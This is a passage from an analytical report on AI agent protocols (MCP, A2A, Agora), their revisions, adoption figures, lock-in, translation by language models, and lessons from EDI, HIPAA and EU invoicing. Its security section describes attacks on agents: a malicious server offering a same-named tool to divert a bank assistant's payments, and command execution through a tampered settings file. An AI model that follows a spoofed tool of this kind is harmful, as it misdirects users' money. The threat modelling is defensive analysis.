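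The same concentration can split protocols along company lines, as it has in shopping, where Google and OpenAI back different ones. But such a split is also easier to end than the one in EDI, where X12's members could not make its users switch. IBM could merge ACP into A2A, and Google and OpenAI could merge their shopping protocols while few merchants have built for either.

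## Which early choices in agent protocols are becoming hard to change

Merging the two shopping protocols would spare merchants the work of supporting both, but it would also leave them with a single set of design decisions. Once nearly everyone uses the same protocol, its early mistakes affect them all, and correcting one means getting thousands of separate developers to change their software.

Agent protocols went through two large corrections in 2026. MCP's maintainers removed the opening handshake in July, and the A2A project changed its message format in version 1.0, which it froze around March.

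### How MCP dropped its handshake

Under the old version of MCP, City Garages' purchasing software had to send an "initialize" request with its protocol version and optional features before it could look up brake pads. The stock server could reply with a session number, which the software then had to attach to every later request. If the chain ran the stock server on three machines, it had to route each client back to the machine that had issued its number, or give all three a shared record of sessions.

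*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) traces this design to MCP's original setting, in which an application connected to a program on the same laptop. The handshake added little overhead there, but it became a burden when companies began to run servers for many users at once.

The July version's self-contained requests removed that burden, but servers that kept data in the session must now keep it elsewhere. For example, a shop's server can give a customer's basket a number, and the AI model passes that number back with each call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project argues that this is often better than the old method, because the model can see the number and use it with other tools. But according to InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026), applications take on more work, such as making sure that a request sent twice takes effect only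 once.

Companies that run servers at scale gained the most. GitHub removed a session database, which saved a write for every handshake and a read for every request, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Small projects also became easier. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, the independent developer Willison (2026) describes building three MCP tools in the week of the release.

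### When old and new MCP software meet

Existing connections kept working on 28 July because a server can support both versions and a client can try the new one before falling back to the handshake.

| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New, with fallback | Old | The client tries the new version, then uses the handshake |
| New only | Old | The connection fails |
| Old | New only | The connection fails |
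| Old or new | Answers both | The connection works |

Fallback adds a request to each new connection unless the client already knows the server's version. Some old servers on a user's own computer never answer the unfamiliar request, so the client has to wait for a time-out before it tries the handshake, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have set no date for retiring old versions of the protocol. Under a rule the project now has, a feature due for removal stays in the specification for at least twelve months, or ninety days under an exception for faster removal. Jaiswal notes that MCP had no formal removal policy before. The project also promised to fix bugs in its old TypeScript software kit for at least six months after the replacement came out, until at least late January 2027.

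### How many MCP servers have moved

Public servers have moved to the new version of MCP much more slowly than the foundation suggested soon after the release, when it wrote that MCP's users had adopted it "almost immediately". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) picked 1,000 servers at random from the official MCP registry for *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. On 24 October and 24 November, they sent each server a new-style request and an old handshake, without logging in, and recorded which got a valid answer.

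| Server's response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only the old handshake | 499 | 400 |
| Answered both | 98 | 123 |
| Answered only the new request | 29 | 26 |
| Required a login | 292 | 275 |
| Out of reach, or gave another answer | 82 | 176 |

Among servers that revealed a version, 80 percent supported only the old version in October and 73 percent in November. Part of the drop came from old-version servers going offline, including 46 at a single host. Of the 422 old-version servers that revealed a version in both months, 27 (6.4 percent) had added the new version by November. But 17 of those 27 had required a login for the new-style request in October, so they may already have supported the new version. Among the 386 servers that did not block this request in October, only 10 (2.6 percent) added the new version.

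Half of the old servers would move in about ten months at the higher rate and in more than two years at the lower one. Two measurements a month apart can't show whether either rate will last.

Developers are also still adding servers that use only the old version. Wang and colleagues could retrieve the history of 991 entries, of which 581 first appeared in the registry after late August, when the new version was already a month old. Only 501 servers of any age were outside the old-only group in October, so at least 80 of the 581 were in it. If the recent servers resembled the rest, the number was closer to 290. X12's installed base likewise kept growing while its members planned to leave it.

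These figures count registry entries, so a hobbyist's server counts the same as one with a million users. Nearly three in ten servers required a login, and those probably include many that businesses rely on. The large companies that moved first may handle most of the traffic. If so, the foundation's account and the measurements could both be roughly right.

### The new message format in A2A 1.0

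A2A 1.0 changed what almost every message looks like. In the old format, the text part of City Garages' order would be:

```
{"kind": "text",
 "text": "Please supply these brake pads by 15 December."}
```

In the new format it is:

```
{"text": "Please supply these brake pads by 15 December."}
```

The field name now shows what kind of content follows. The task state "completed" became "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED", the main operations got new names, and the Agent Card now lists several addresses instead of one. The card had already moved to a new web address in July 2025, so a client built in A2A's first months would look for it in the wrong place.

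An old client that waits for the state "completed" could keep waiting after the parts maker's agent has finished. To prevent this, A2A's official software kits include a compatibility mode for the previous version, 0.3. But the kits were released at different times, and Ghumare points out that the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 only on 22 July, four months after the specification froze. A company that used both Python and JavaScript had to wait for it or run two formats side by side.

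The project does not appear to have announced when the compatibility mode will end, and nobody seems to have counted how many A2A agents have moved.

### Weak lock-in with rising costs

Both revisions suggest that lock-in to the technical design of these protocols was still weak in 2026. MCP's maintainers changed the protocol's most basic exchange and released working software in four languages the same day, and most server owners had no urgent changes to make. By contrast, when X12's members voted for a new standard, most of their users never adopted it.

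The slow pace of server updates is poor evidence of strong lock-in, because fallback keeps old servers working and their owners have little reason to hurry. A good translator also reduces the pressure to switch in the switching model. If AI companies removed handshake support from ChatGPT and Claude, server owners would have to update or lose many of their users.

Users can also bypass MCP. Willison points out that an agent with a command line and internet access can do most of what MCP does, though with more security risks.

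Changing the protocol is still getting harder. In November, servers that accepted the handshake replied with four older versions, and 17 of them still used the original from November 2024. Each revision that some servers don't adopt adds to what a client must support to reach them all. A similar break in 2027 could also disrupt far more work, because use is growing quickly. By August, ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP had reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

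MCP's maintainers wrote that the July change "needed a clean break" and that they expect later revisions not to require changes to developers' connection code. That makes MCP safer to build on but also makes the July design harder to replace.

### Lessons from internet protocols

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues compared agent protocols with those of the internet, where some early choices lasted for decades. One early change happened quickly when ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, permanently disabled its first protocol on 1 January 1983, leaving only TCP/IP. But ARPANET was a small network run as a single US defence project, while later reformers had to persuade many independent organizations.

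The early internet connected researchers who mostly trusted one another, so its designers gave security a low priority. Engineers later wrote secure versions of several protocols, but people were slow to adopt them.

| Improvement | Problem it addresses | Uptake | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS (2000) | Others can read or alter web traffic | Half of the most popular sites still lacked it by default in 2017 | Certificates cost money and were hard to install |
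| IPv6 (1998) | The older system has too few addresses | About 50% of users | Early adopters paid to bridge two incompatible systems |
| DNSSEC (2005) | Attackers can forge a site's numerical address | Under 10% | Little benefit until others adopt it |
| RPKI | Networks can make false claims about routes | Recently reached 50% | Organizations had to coordinate |

HTTPS became common only after a free service made certificates easy to get, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it on federal websites.

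Bucknall and colleagues see the same risk in how MCP applications register with servers. One method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets an application sign itself up with a server's login system. They cite a study that found a flaw in this method on 96.6 percent of the servers tested. MCP adopted a replacement in November 2025 but kept the old method as a fallback. In July 2026, the MCP project marked the old method for removal in a future version.

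Another example is that applications start MCP servers on a user's own computer by running a command from a settings file. In April 2026 the company OX Security warned that an attacker who can change this file can run any command. One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified servers, but existing servers would have stopped working until their developers published the necessary descriptions. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings file is trustworthy, and that each application's developer is responsible for safeguards. The official registry has also put off checks such as scanning servers' source code.

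The fallback that made the July change easy is much less useful for security. A client can return to the old handshake without harm, but if an application will still start unverified servers, an attacker can supply one. The fix therefore protects few people until developers remove the old method. The incentives also differ, because large operators saved money by dropping the handshake, whereas server authors would do much of the work of verification and users would get most of the benefit.

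Client registration is the better evidence of lock-in in MCP, because the maintainers had a replacement and still kept the flawed method for compatibility. The dispute over local servers is weak evidence, because it is partly about who should be responsible. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have shown that MCP already has a security deficit.

MCP's governance may be harder to change than its messages. Its two lead maintainers hold their positions for life, and contributors cannot remove them. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols, ten randomly chosen participants appoint many of the leaders, and a similar committee can dismiss them. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse MCP's leaders of abuse, and they accept that concentrated authority might help those leaders put security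 first. It probably also made the July revision easier.

### Security choices in four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) examines the design choices in more detail. It compares MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol in which agents agree on how to communicate by exchanging written descriptions. It scores twelve weaknesses in each protocol as likelihood times impact, both rated from one to three.

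| Design choice | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | No strict check | Standard web logins | Agents declare their own | Cryptographic identifiers |
| Unique names | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced | Built into the identifiers |
| Limits on access | Login tokens rarely expire | No strict expiry rule | Temporary rights may persist | Tokens may work across layers |
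| Protection against a return to unsafe versions | No required version or signature | Left to each company | Agents may accept old descriptions | Optional |
| Overall risk | High | Medium | High | Lower, but mixed |

Anbiaee and colleagues assigned the scores by judgment from the specifications, because there were few real incidents to count. The choices differ greatly in how many people must act to change them. For example, City Garages can shorten the life of its own login tokens in an afternoon.

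Linking each tool to its provider is much harder. Anbiaee and colleagues describe a bank whose assistant connects to an approved payment server and an attacker's server, which both offer a tool with the same name. MCP has no standard cryptographic link between a tool and its provider, so a client that chooses by name and description may send the payment request to the attacker. Server authors would have to publish such links and client developers would have to check them, but as with DNSSEC, neither group gains much until the other acts.

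Anbiaee and colleagues warn that weaknesses in how agents first register and prove their identity become systemic and hard to fix later. ANP has the strongest design for this, but most large companies have backed A2A. As more of them build on A2A, switching to ANP's identifiers would require more rewriting.

### Open protocols and closed platforms

A company can use open protocols throughout and still find it hard to leave its AI supplier, because protocols are only one source of lock-in.

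| Place | What is open | What a user might have to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The specifications of MCP and A2A | Connection code |
| Registry | The official MCP registry | Listings and usage records in AI companies' own directories |
| Identity system | The login standards | Staff groups, permissions and approvals |
| Model and platform | Usually little beyond the connection | Instructions, tested workflows and private connections |

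The official MCP registry had 49,562 records in October. Claude's own directory lists just over 950 servers, and millions of people use them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). To appear there, a toolmaker has to submit its server to Anthropic. Once the server is listed, the toolmaker gets a dashboard of its errors and usage in Claude's products, but learns little from it about how the server performs in ChatGPT.

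Identity systems can move lock-in from the AI supplier to the identity provider. With one MCP extension, a company approves a server once and employees get access through the company's identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. Copes notes in *Stateless MCP* that the client, the server, the authorization service and the identity provider must all support this. City Garages could then change AI suppliers without rebuilding its staff permissions if the new supplier also supports the extension, but changing identity providers would be harder.

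Private connections tie a company more closely to its AI supplier. Anthropic is testing tunnels that link Claude to servers inside a company's network without exposing those servers to the internet. A company that relies on these tunnels would need another way to connect a different supplier's agent.

One of the July changes marks a feature called sampling for removal, which may also increase dependence on particular models. Sampling lets an MCP server use the AI model in the user's application, so a parts catalogue could summarize a repair manual with whichever model City Garages already has. The maintainers made the change partly because sampling made security harder to assess, and they advise developers to connect directly to a model company instead. The catalogue's developer must then choose a company and write code for its interface, and MCP does nothing to make a later switch easier.

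## Whether language models can translate between incompatible protocols

Until recently, a company that wanted to change protocols, or to reach partners on a different one, had to pay programmers to build the connection. An AI model can now read a specification and write a converter in minutes. It can also skip the converter and work out the details with the other side's agent in plain English. This is the best reason to think EDI is a poor precedent, because an EDI program could handle only the cases its programmers had planned for.

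Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that AI agents will make it cheap for any two digital services to exchange data, and that companies won't be able to prevent it. If a company offers no API, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, which tests how well agents complete tasks on websites, the best score rose from about 9 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78 percent. If Marro and Torr are right, choosing a losing protocol would do a company very little harm.

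### KQML and FIPA ACL

In the 1990s, researchers took the opposite approach and defined the meaning of agents' messages in advance, using formal logic. The main results were KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. A KQML message names an act, such as telling or asking, along with a sender, a receiver and some content. In a simplified version of the notation in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, the parts maker's agent could report its stock like this:

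```
tell(PartsMaker, CityGarages, "BP-7 is in stock")
```

The computer scientists Labrou and Finin defined such acts by what the sender and receiver must believe, know, want or intend before and after the message. FIPA ACL likewise requires a sender to believe a statement before sending it.

These definitions were exact, but nobody could check whether a program followed them. If the parts maker's agent is an old stock database with a new connection, it is unclear what would count as a belief. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) points out that there is no principled way to assign beliefs to arbitrary software. According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), critics complained that agents would need "some form of mindreading" to verify one another's messages. One of them, Michael Wooldridge,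 also warned that checking a program against such complex logic could take too much computation.

The languages also left much of a message's content unspecified. *A Multi-agent Based Digital Preservation Model* (2014) notes that FIPA ACL does not prescribe a language for the content. "Tell" therefore had a formal meaning, but developers had to write vocabularies by hand to define terms such as "in stock". *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) describes the resulting systems as often too rigid for open-ended use and hard to connect to web software.

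MCP and A2A define much less and rely on a model to interpret the rest. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Yuan and colleagues examined 18 agent protocols and found that most handle delivery and format increasingly well but give little help with meaning. Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. An A2A agent can pause its task to ask the same question, but A2A cannot make it notice the ambiguity.

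### Agora

Agora, an earlier design that Wooldridge worked on, lets the models write the agreement themselves. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off behind the design. Agents can express almost any request in English, but both sides must then run a model for every message. A fixed format takes much less computation to process, but someone has to program it first. Agora therefore handles common and rare exchanges differently.

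| Kind of exchange | What the agents use |
|---|---|
| Frequent, with an existing standard | The standard, with programs that people wrote |
| Less frequent, or without a standard | A format the models agree on, with programs the models write |
| Frequent for one side only | The same kind of format, which one side handles with a program and the other with a model |
| Rare, or after a program fails | Natural language |

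The agents record each format in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything another agent needs to use the format. The document's identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from the text, so any edit changes it. The sender attaches the hash to its message. If the receiver already has a program for that document, it runs the program. Otherwise it downloads the document and has its model read the message. Once such messages become common, the model can write a program to handle them. This would also solve the EDI problem of mismatched editions, since two companies that use the same hash have the same text.

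In a small demonstration, an agent for a London tour company requested forecasts from a weather agent. The two started in English, then agreed on a format that gave the temperature in degrees Celsius and rainfall in millimetres. Negotiating the format and writing programs to handle it cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the agreement paid for itself by the third forecast.

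The researchers then connected 85 assistants to 15 services, such as taxis, hotels and restaurants, and gave them 1,000 requests. With Agora, the model calls cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only English. The agents also shared their protocol documents, and some formats became common without any central body choosing them.

Those prices date from 2024, and models have since become far cheaper. The proportions may hold up better, because running a short program will nearly always cost less than running a model. But a lower cost doesn't show that the agents ordered the right meal or booked the right room.

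The agents in the demonstration also had no reason to disagree. Agora makes agreements easier to reach, but it wouldn't have given Detroit's car makers a reason to agree on how to list cartons and pallets.

### Tests of models on converting data

No one appears to have published a test of how accurately language models convert X12 or EDIFACT messages, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of data.

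Models are already good at matching fields in simple tables. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to combine nine datasets in three projects, covering video games, companies and music. The model matched all 67 fields correctly, as graduate students had done by hand, even where the columns had names like "Attribute_1". Setting up each project with the model cost about $10. The parts maker in the RTI study paid about $5,000 to add one customer, though that job was larger. Steiner and Bizer's datasets were single tables with at most ten columns, and each field had a simple counterpart.

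Larger formats are harder. *ConStruM* (2026) reports that a system using GPT-4.1 chose the right field in 61.3 percent of 155 decisions when matching hospital records to a common medical format. Newer models would probably do better, but a retail order can have 98 segments, so translating one seems more like this task than like handling a table of albums.

A model that finds the right data field must also fill it with the right value. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability* (Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve freely available models on the boundaries of 222 farm fields. The models had to convert these from a format based on that of the tractor maker John Deere into GeoJSON, a common format for maps. In one test they converted each record themselves, and in the other they wrote a program to do it.

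The best model converted more than 99 percent of the records correctly when it worked on them directly, while most of the others managed less than 20 percent. The researchers then asked for each field's area in acres instead of hectares, and every direct conversion failed. Programs that the best model wrote to do the conversion still succeeded 75 percent of the time.

The complete failure overstates the problem. Scoring required an exact match, so a model could get the acreage right to six digits and still fail. The paper's printed example is also wrong. It pairs 0.0922 hectares with 0.2479 acres, but the correct figure is about 0.228. Most of the expected answers must have been right, since the programs matched 75 percent of them, but the example shows that people also get units wrong.

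*SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) tested six models on ten conversion tasks, and the best setup succeeded 90 percent of the time. The models almost always found the right fields, so most of the errors were in the values. Units caused trouble even though the test allowed for small rounding differences. One of the hardest tasks included converting sensor readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit. On average, the models succeeded 56 percent of the time when they converted the data directly and 50 percent when they wrote programs.

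GPT-5 failed the sensor task every time, while the older GPT-4o got every direct conversion right. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that models built to reason at length may overthink simple tasks. But results this consistent could also mean that the models interpreted an unclear instruction differently. With only one example of each task, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Other errors can be just as hard to see. tianpan.co's *LLMs as Universal Protocol Translators* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes two. In one, a model turns the code "001234" into the number 1234. In the other, a list becomes a single value because every test example had only one item. A converter with the second error would pass its tests on orders for one product and then drop the oil filters from City Garages' order.

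### Bridges between agent protocols

Developers have also designed gateways that connect the agent protocols themselves. *Co-TAP* (2025) describes one that lets an ACP client reach an A2A agent, or presents an agent as an MCP tool. If both sides use compatible protocols, the gateway lets them communicate directly. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) proposes translating MCP, A2A and ACP through a neutral format. *LLM-Rosetta* (2026) takes the same approach to connect different AI companies' programming interfaces.

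Much of this work doesn't need a language model. Once a developer has decided how an A2A task corresponds to an MCP tool call, ordinary code can convert one to the other every time. But that code would normally pass City Garages' "qty" field along unchanged, so the order could arrive correctly formatted and still mean something different to the parts maker.

According to *Agentic Communication Networks*, a gateway should preserve the sender's authority and the context of the task along with the message, and should keep urgent or safety-critical control away from the language model. In a robotics prototype the paper describes, interpreting requests and calling tools caused much of the delay.

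### A brake pad order with the wrong unit

Suppose the parts maker sells brake pads in boxes of four at 57.00 a box. City Garages' agent orders 200 single pads at 14.25 each, but the order doesn't state the unit. The parts maker's order system counts boxes, though its documentation doesn't mention this. An AI model reads the documentation and writes a converter that copies 200 into the quantity field. The warehouse ships 800 pads worth 11,400 instead of 200 worth 2,850.

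The model found the right field and wrote code that runs, which programmers used to do at much greater cost. But it had the same incomplete documentation that a programmer would have had, such as the VDA document that did not mention decimals. Zhu and colleagues see the same weakness in laboratory agents that read equipment manuals as they work, since the results depend on how good the manuals are.

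A model may still do better than an old EDI translator, because it can notice that something looks wrong. In Steiner and Bizer's music data, ordinary code accepted an album length of 2,000 minutes. The figure was probably in seconds, and Steiner and Bizer suggest that an AI agent with some knowledge of albums could write code to catch such cases. A model that compared City Garages' price with the price list would see that 14.25 is a quarter of 57.00 and might work out that the order was for single pads.

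However, someone has to either have the model look at each order or write the comparison into the converter. In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, new conversions took about 10 to 100 seconds on average, while a finished program took less than a thousandth of a second. Companies with many orders will therefore prefer programs, but a program repeats a mistake on every order until someone finds it.

| Check | Would it catch the 800 pads? |
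|---|---|
| Syntax | No, the message is well formed |
| Required fields and data types | No, 200 is a valid quantity |
| Signature on the order | No, it identifies the signer and not the unit |
| Comparison with the price list | Yes, if someone has built it in |
| Spending limit of 5,000 | Yes, if it applies to the parts maker's total |
| Confirmation that states the number of single pads | Yes, if City Garages compares it with its order |

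Larsen and Moghaddam's system has three safeguards, but they would probably not help here. The system first checks the converted data against the required format. If that check fails, it asks the model for several answers and takes a vote. If the vote also fails, it uses fixed rules to produce the best result it can. The faulty order would pass the format check, so the other two safeguards would never run. Larsen and Moghaddam designed the system always to return something because they consider a failed conversion worse than an imperfect one. For a purchase order, a rejection would usually be better, since City Garages could correct the order and resend it.

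Translation also invalidates digital signatures. A signature covers the exact text that City Garages signed, so it no longer matches after a converter rewrites the order. The converter's own signature would authenticate only the converter, as with a bridge to ANP. If the parts maker also keeps the signed original, it can at least show later that City Garages wrote 200 without a unit.

That record would not establish who should pay for the 600 extra pads. City Garages left out the unit, the parts maker failed to document its boxes, and a third company may have supplied the model. If the two agents first connected that morning, there may be no implementation guide or contract to show who was at fault. A more accurate model would make such disputes rarer, but the companies would still need a way to resolve the ones that occurred.

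An audit is easier if the model writes a program to convert the orders, because an investigator can rerun it and get the same result, while a model that converts each order directly may give a different answer the second time. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), on software for checking railway data, proposes logging every suggestion from the model with the verdict of a separate rule-based checker, and having an engineer confirm the result. But a wrong or missing rule still lets errors through, so people have to review the rules. In the brake pad order, the checker would help only if someone had already written a rule about boxes.

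### Will standards matter less, or will companies stop trying to agree?

Marro and Torr's prediction fits field names and message formats well. If a model can match fields for about $10, it matters much less whether a partner writes "qty" or "quantity". A supplier whose 21 customers all use different formats could have a model write the converters and spend its money on testing them. A split between agent protocols that differ only in field names and message formats would do much less harm than the one in EDI.

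Even so, Marro and Torr don't expect shared protocols to disappear. They support A2A and MCP, with adapters in case the field splits anyway. They also warn that AI-written connections can silently corrupt data and leave companies with code that nobody has reviewed. Lock-in could also shift from the protocols to the companies that supply the agents. Agora, which Marro helped design, also uses established standards, where they exist, for frequent exchanges.

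The opposite worry is that translation will work so well that companies stop trying to agree on a standard. In the earlier switching model, a better translator made a common standard less worthwhile. But AI should also make switching cheaper, whereas the model held that cost at $5,000. If the translator keeps 95 percent of the value, a joint move pays off within five years only if switching costs each company less than $2,500. At 99 percent, the limit is $500. If AI reduced translation losses and switching costs by the same proportion, the decision would stay the same, though less money would be at stake.

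Both predictions are probably partly right. Differences in format will matter less, and companies will also have less reason to agree on what their messages mean. Once conversion costs almost nothing, suppliers can no longer cite the expense when they ask large buyers for a common format. They would have to cite wrong deliveries instead, which are hard to count if nobody notices that a translation caused them.

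## What governments and standards bodies can do to change the outcome

A supplier that cannot persuade its large customers to agree on a format can ask a government or standards body to step in. NIST publications differ on how much that helps. In 1995, Aronoff and Hsing wrote that imposing uniformity for its own sake, on users who do not agree that a standard is useful, is generally "ineffective and counter-productive". They thought a government could reasonably find out how much users' needs overlapped, and urge everyone to conform once the users agreed.

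Nine years later, White and colleagues argued that companies left to themselves invest too little in standards. Any company can use a good standard without having helped to pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Companies also have different incentives, and may invest in systems that suit them but not their industry. By the study's figures, an average car parts plant, with $30 million in annual shipments, would spend almost $500,000 a year handling orders, deliveries and payments by traditional methods, and about $150,000 with well-integrated systems. The plant would save about $350,000 a year even if other companies paid for the standards.

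White and colleagues do not recommend compulsion either, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. They propose research funding, subsidies and a neutral government agency that takes part in standards work. They expect the agency to succeed only if companies accept its leadership.

The harder problem is to tell why users refuse to switch, because their reasons aren't visible from outside. In the earlier switching model, some companies would lose money even if everyone moved to the new standard, while others would gain from a joint move but lose by moving alone. A mandate harms the first group and helps the second.

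### Public purchasing

A government can influence a standard without regulating anyone by choosing which formats it uses for its own purchases. Its suppliers then have a reason to support those formats, and can offer them to other customers too. The US government began trying this with EDI in September 1991, through a purchasing rule called FIPS 161. The 1996 edition, FIPS 161-2, did not require agencies to use EDI, but any agency that built an EDI system had to use X12, EDIFACT or, for some medical data, HL7.

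The government's preference for EDIFACT over X12 grew stronger. According to Aronoff and Hsing, the 1993 edition set no preference for domestic trade. In 1996, a year after their warning about uniformity, NIST told agencies to use EDIFACT for new or substantially upgraded domestic links unless it demonstrably cost more. Agencies also had to consider which standard their suppliers' industry already used. For most foreign trade, agencies had to use EDIFACT for new links and start planning to convert the old ones.

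Suppose an army depot in 1997 wanted to order brake pads from a parts maker that already used X12 with its other customers. The depot had to consider EDIFACT first. To use it, the parts maker would have needed new maps and staff training, and would probably have passed on the cost. The depot could then have used X12 by showing that EDIFACT cost more. The preference for EDIFACT was therefore stronger for new systems than in the industries whose existing systems kept X12 in use. NIST called the long-term use of more than one family of standards "unacceptably inefficient", but it let agencies keep any working link that used an approved standard.

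The rule was stricter about formats that individual industries had written. Agencies had five years from 1991 to stop using them, with a later deadline for health care and extra time if no equivalent X12 or EDIFACT message existed. An agency head could grant a waiver only if complying would seriously harm the agency's work, and had to report the waiver to NIST and Congress. These terms could reduce many formats to two or three, but did not settle the contest between X12 and EDIFACT.

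FIPS 161-2 also dealt with the options inside each standard. It set up a committee of federal agencies to choose one implementation guide for each use of a message, and required agencies to follow it. A company that sold brake pads to both the army and the park service would then have to handle only one version of a federal purchase order, a uniformity that Detroit's car makers never gave their suppliers.

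The nearest counterpart for agents is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched in February 2026. It is not a purchasing rule. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists voluntary guidelines, technical meetings, research on agent identity, and National Science Foundation funding for the security of open-source protocols. White and colleagues recommended a similar mix.

So far, NIST has asked more questions about AI agents than it has settled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks companies which identity standards suit agents and how much support they see for MCP. In the same month, senior US officials discussed agent protocols with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI at a summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026).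 In October, NIST was still setting out principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second part of a series. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten practices for dealing with AI systems that act outside their instructions, but these are voluntary.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) thinks the initiative may later shape what federal agencies require of their suppliers. A single federal set of fields for orders and invoices would do more than a rule telling agencies to buy agents that support MCP. Such a rule would change little, because the largest AI companies already support MCP. With a single set of fields, every agent that sells to the government would have to support those fields, and its maker could use them with other customers.

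### Requiring one format: US health care

The United States went further with health insurance by mandating standard formats. Insurers, hospitals and doctors were using about 400 formats for electronic claims when HHS (2000) issued its rule under the 1996 Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule covered eight kinds of exchange, including claims, payments, referrals and questions about whether a patient has insurance. According to the law firm Wiggin, the specifications were in implementation guides from X12's insurance subcommittee, so the mandate settled which options to use as well as the format. The rule also barred trading partners from changing the definition or use of a field by private agreement.

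The rule required every health plan to accept the standard transactions, according to HCFA (2000), the agency that then ran Medicare. *The HIPAA clock begins ticking*, written by a lawyer, explains that doctors could still submit claims on paper but had to use the standard if they sent them electronically. This reversed the usual balance of power in EDI, where a parts supplier had to follow each large customer's guide. A doctor's office could send the same kind of claim to every insurer.

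HHS forecast that the HIPAA transaction standards would save a net $29.9 billion over ten years, but in *HIPAA transaction standards released* Peter Kraus, an analyst at Emory University Hospital, called simplification directed by government "an oxymoron". The original deadline for compliance was October 2002, with another year for small health plans, according to FindLaw's *Cutting Through the Chaos*. Congress then let other organizations apply for an extra year.

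HIPAA gave the health-care sector a common family of formats, and Aronoff and Hsing's warning suggests why it could. The rule mostly chose standards that the industry already accepted and used. An insurer with its own format had little reason to defend the other 399 formats. Insurers probably held back because none wanted to convert before its partners did, and a common deadline removes that obstacle.

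The mandate also made X12 much harder to replace. An American hospital that wanted to send its claims in EDIFACT would now have to get the legal requirement changed as well as persuade its partners. Even moving to a newer edition of X12 takes years. Version 5010 has been compulsory since January 2012. In December 2025, X12 (2025) asked for every mandated transaction to move to its latest version, 8060. The industry group WEDI (2026) then ran a consultation with a survey, written statements and a public hearing. X12 can update its standard much faster, but health plans cannot require a new version until the government changes the rule.

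This slowness has some value because each new version costs hospitals and software makers money, but it does more harm when a needed standard doesn't exist yet. Insurers often ask for medical notes or test results to support a claim, and Congress called for a standard for these attachments in 1996. The first one took effect on 26 May 2026, according to X12, and AHIMA's *CMS Administrative Simplification* (2026) gives May 2028 as the deadline for using it. The government expects it to save $781 million a year, according to CMS's *HHS Finalizes Groundbreaking Rule to Modernize Health Care* (2026), so the thirty-year wait was expensive if that forecast is roughly right.

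The attachments rule also shows how versions accumulate. It uses version 6020 of X12 for the messages and HL7 documents for the clinical data inside them. If claims are still on version 5010 in 2028, hospitals will have to run two editions of X12 at once. CMS (2026) replaced the 2017 HL7 guide it had first proposed with one from 2022, but even that will be six years old by the deadline.

A government can require data to have a common meaning without requiring a common syntax, as HIPAA does when people type claims directly into an insurer's system. HHS first planned to exempt these people because X12 has no format for typing in claims. HHS's *What are the major differences* explains that the final rule dropped the exemption because the standard data elements and their content could still apply. An AI agent that fills in an insurer's web form would presumably have to use the same data.

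### Requiring common meaning: European invoices

The European Union built its invoice standard on that principle. Several member states had written their own electronic invoice formats, so a company that sold to public bodies in three countries could need three. A 2014 directive called for a common standard, and the European Committee for Standardization published it in 2017 as EN 16931. From April 2019, central government bodies had to accept invoices that followed the standard, though countries could give local bodies another year.

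EN 16931 starts with a numbered list of business terms, each with a definition. It then shows where each term goes in two XML formats, UBL and the United Nations' Cross Industry Invoice. If the parts maker bills City Garages for 200 brake pads at 14.25 each, the main terms are:

| Business term | Value | Label in UBL | Label in the UN format |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT-129, quantity | 200 | InvoicedQuantity | BilledQuantity |
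| BT-130, unit | H87, the code for a piece | unitCode | unitCode |
| BT-146, net price | 14.25 | PriceAmount | ChargeAmount, inside a net price block |
| BT-5, currency | EUR | DocumentCurrencyCode | InvoiceCurrencyCode |

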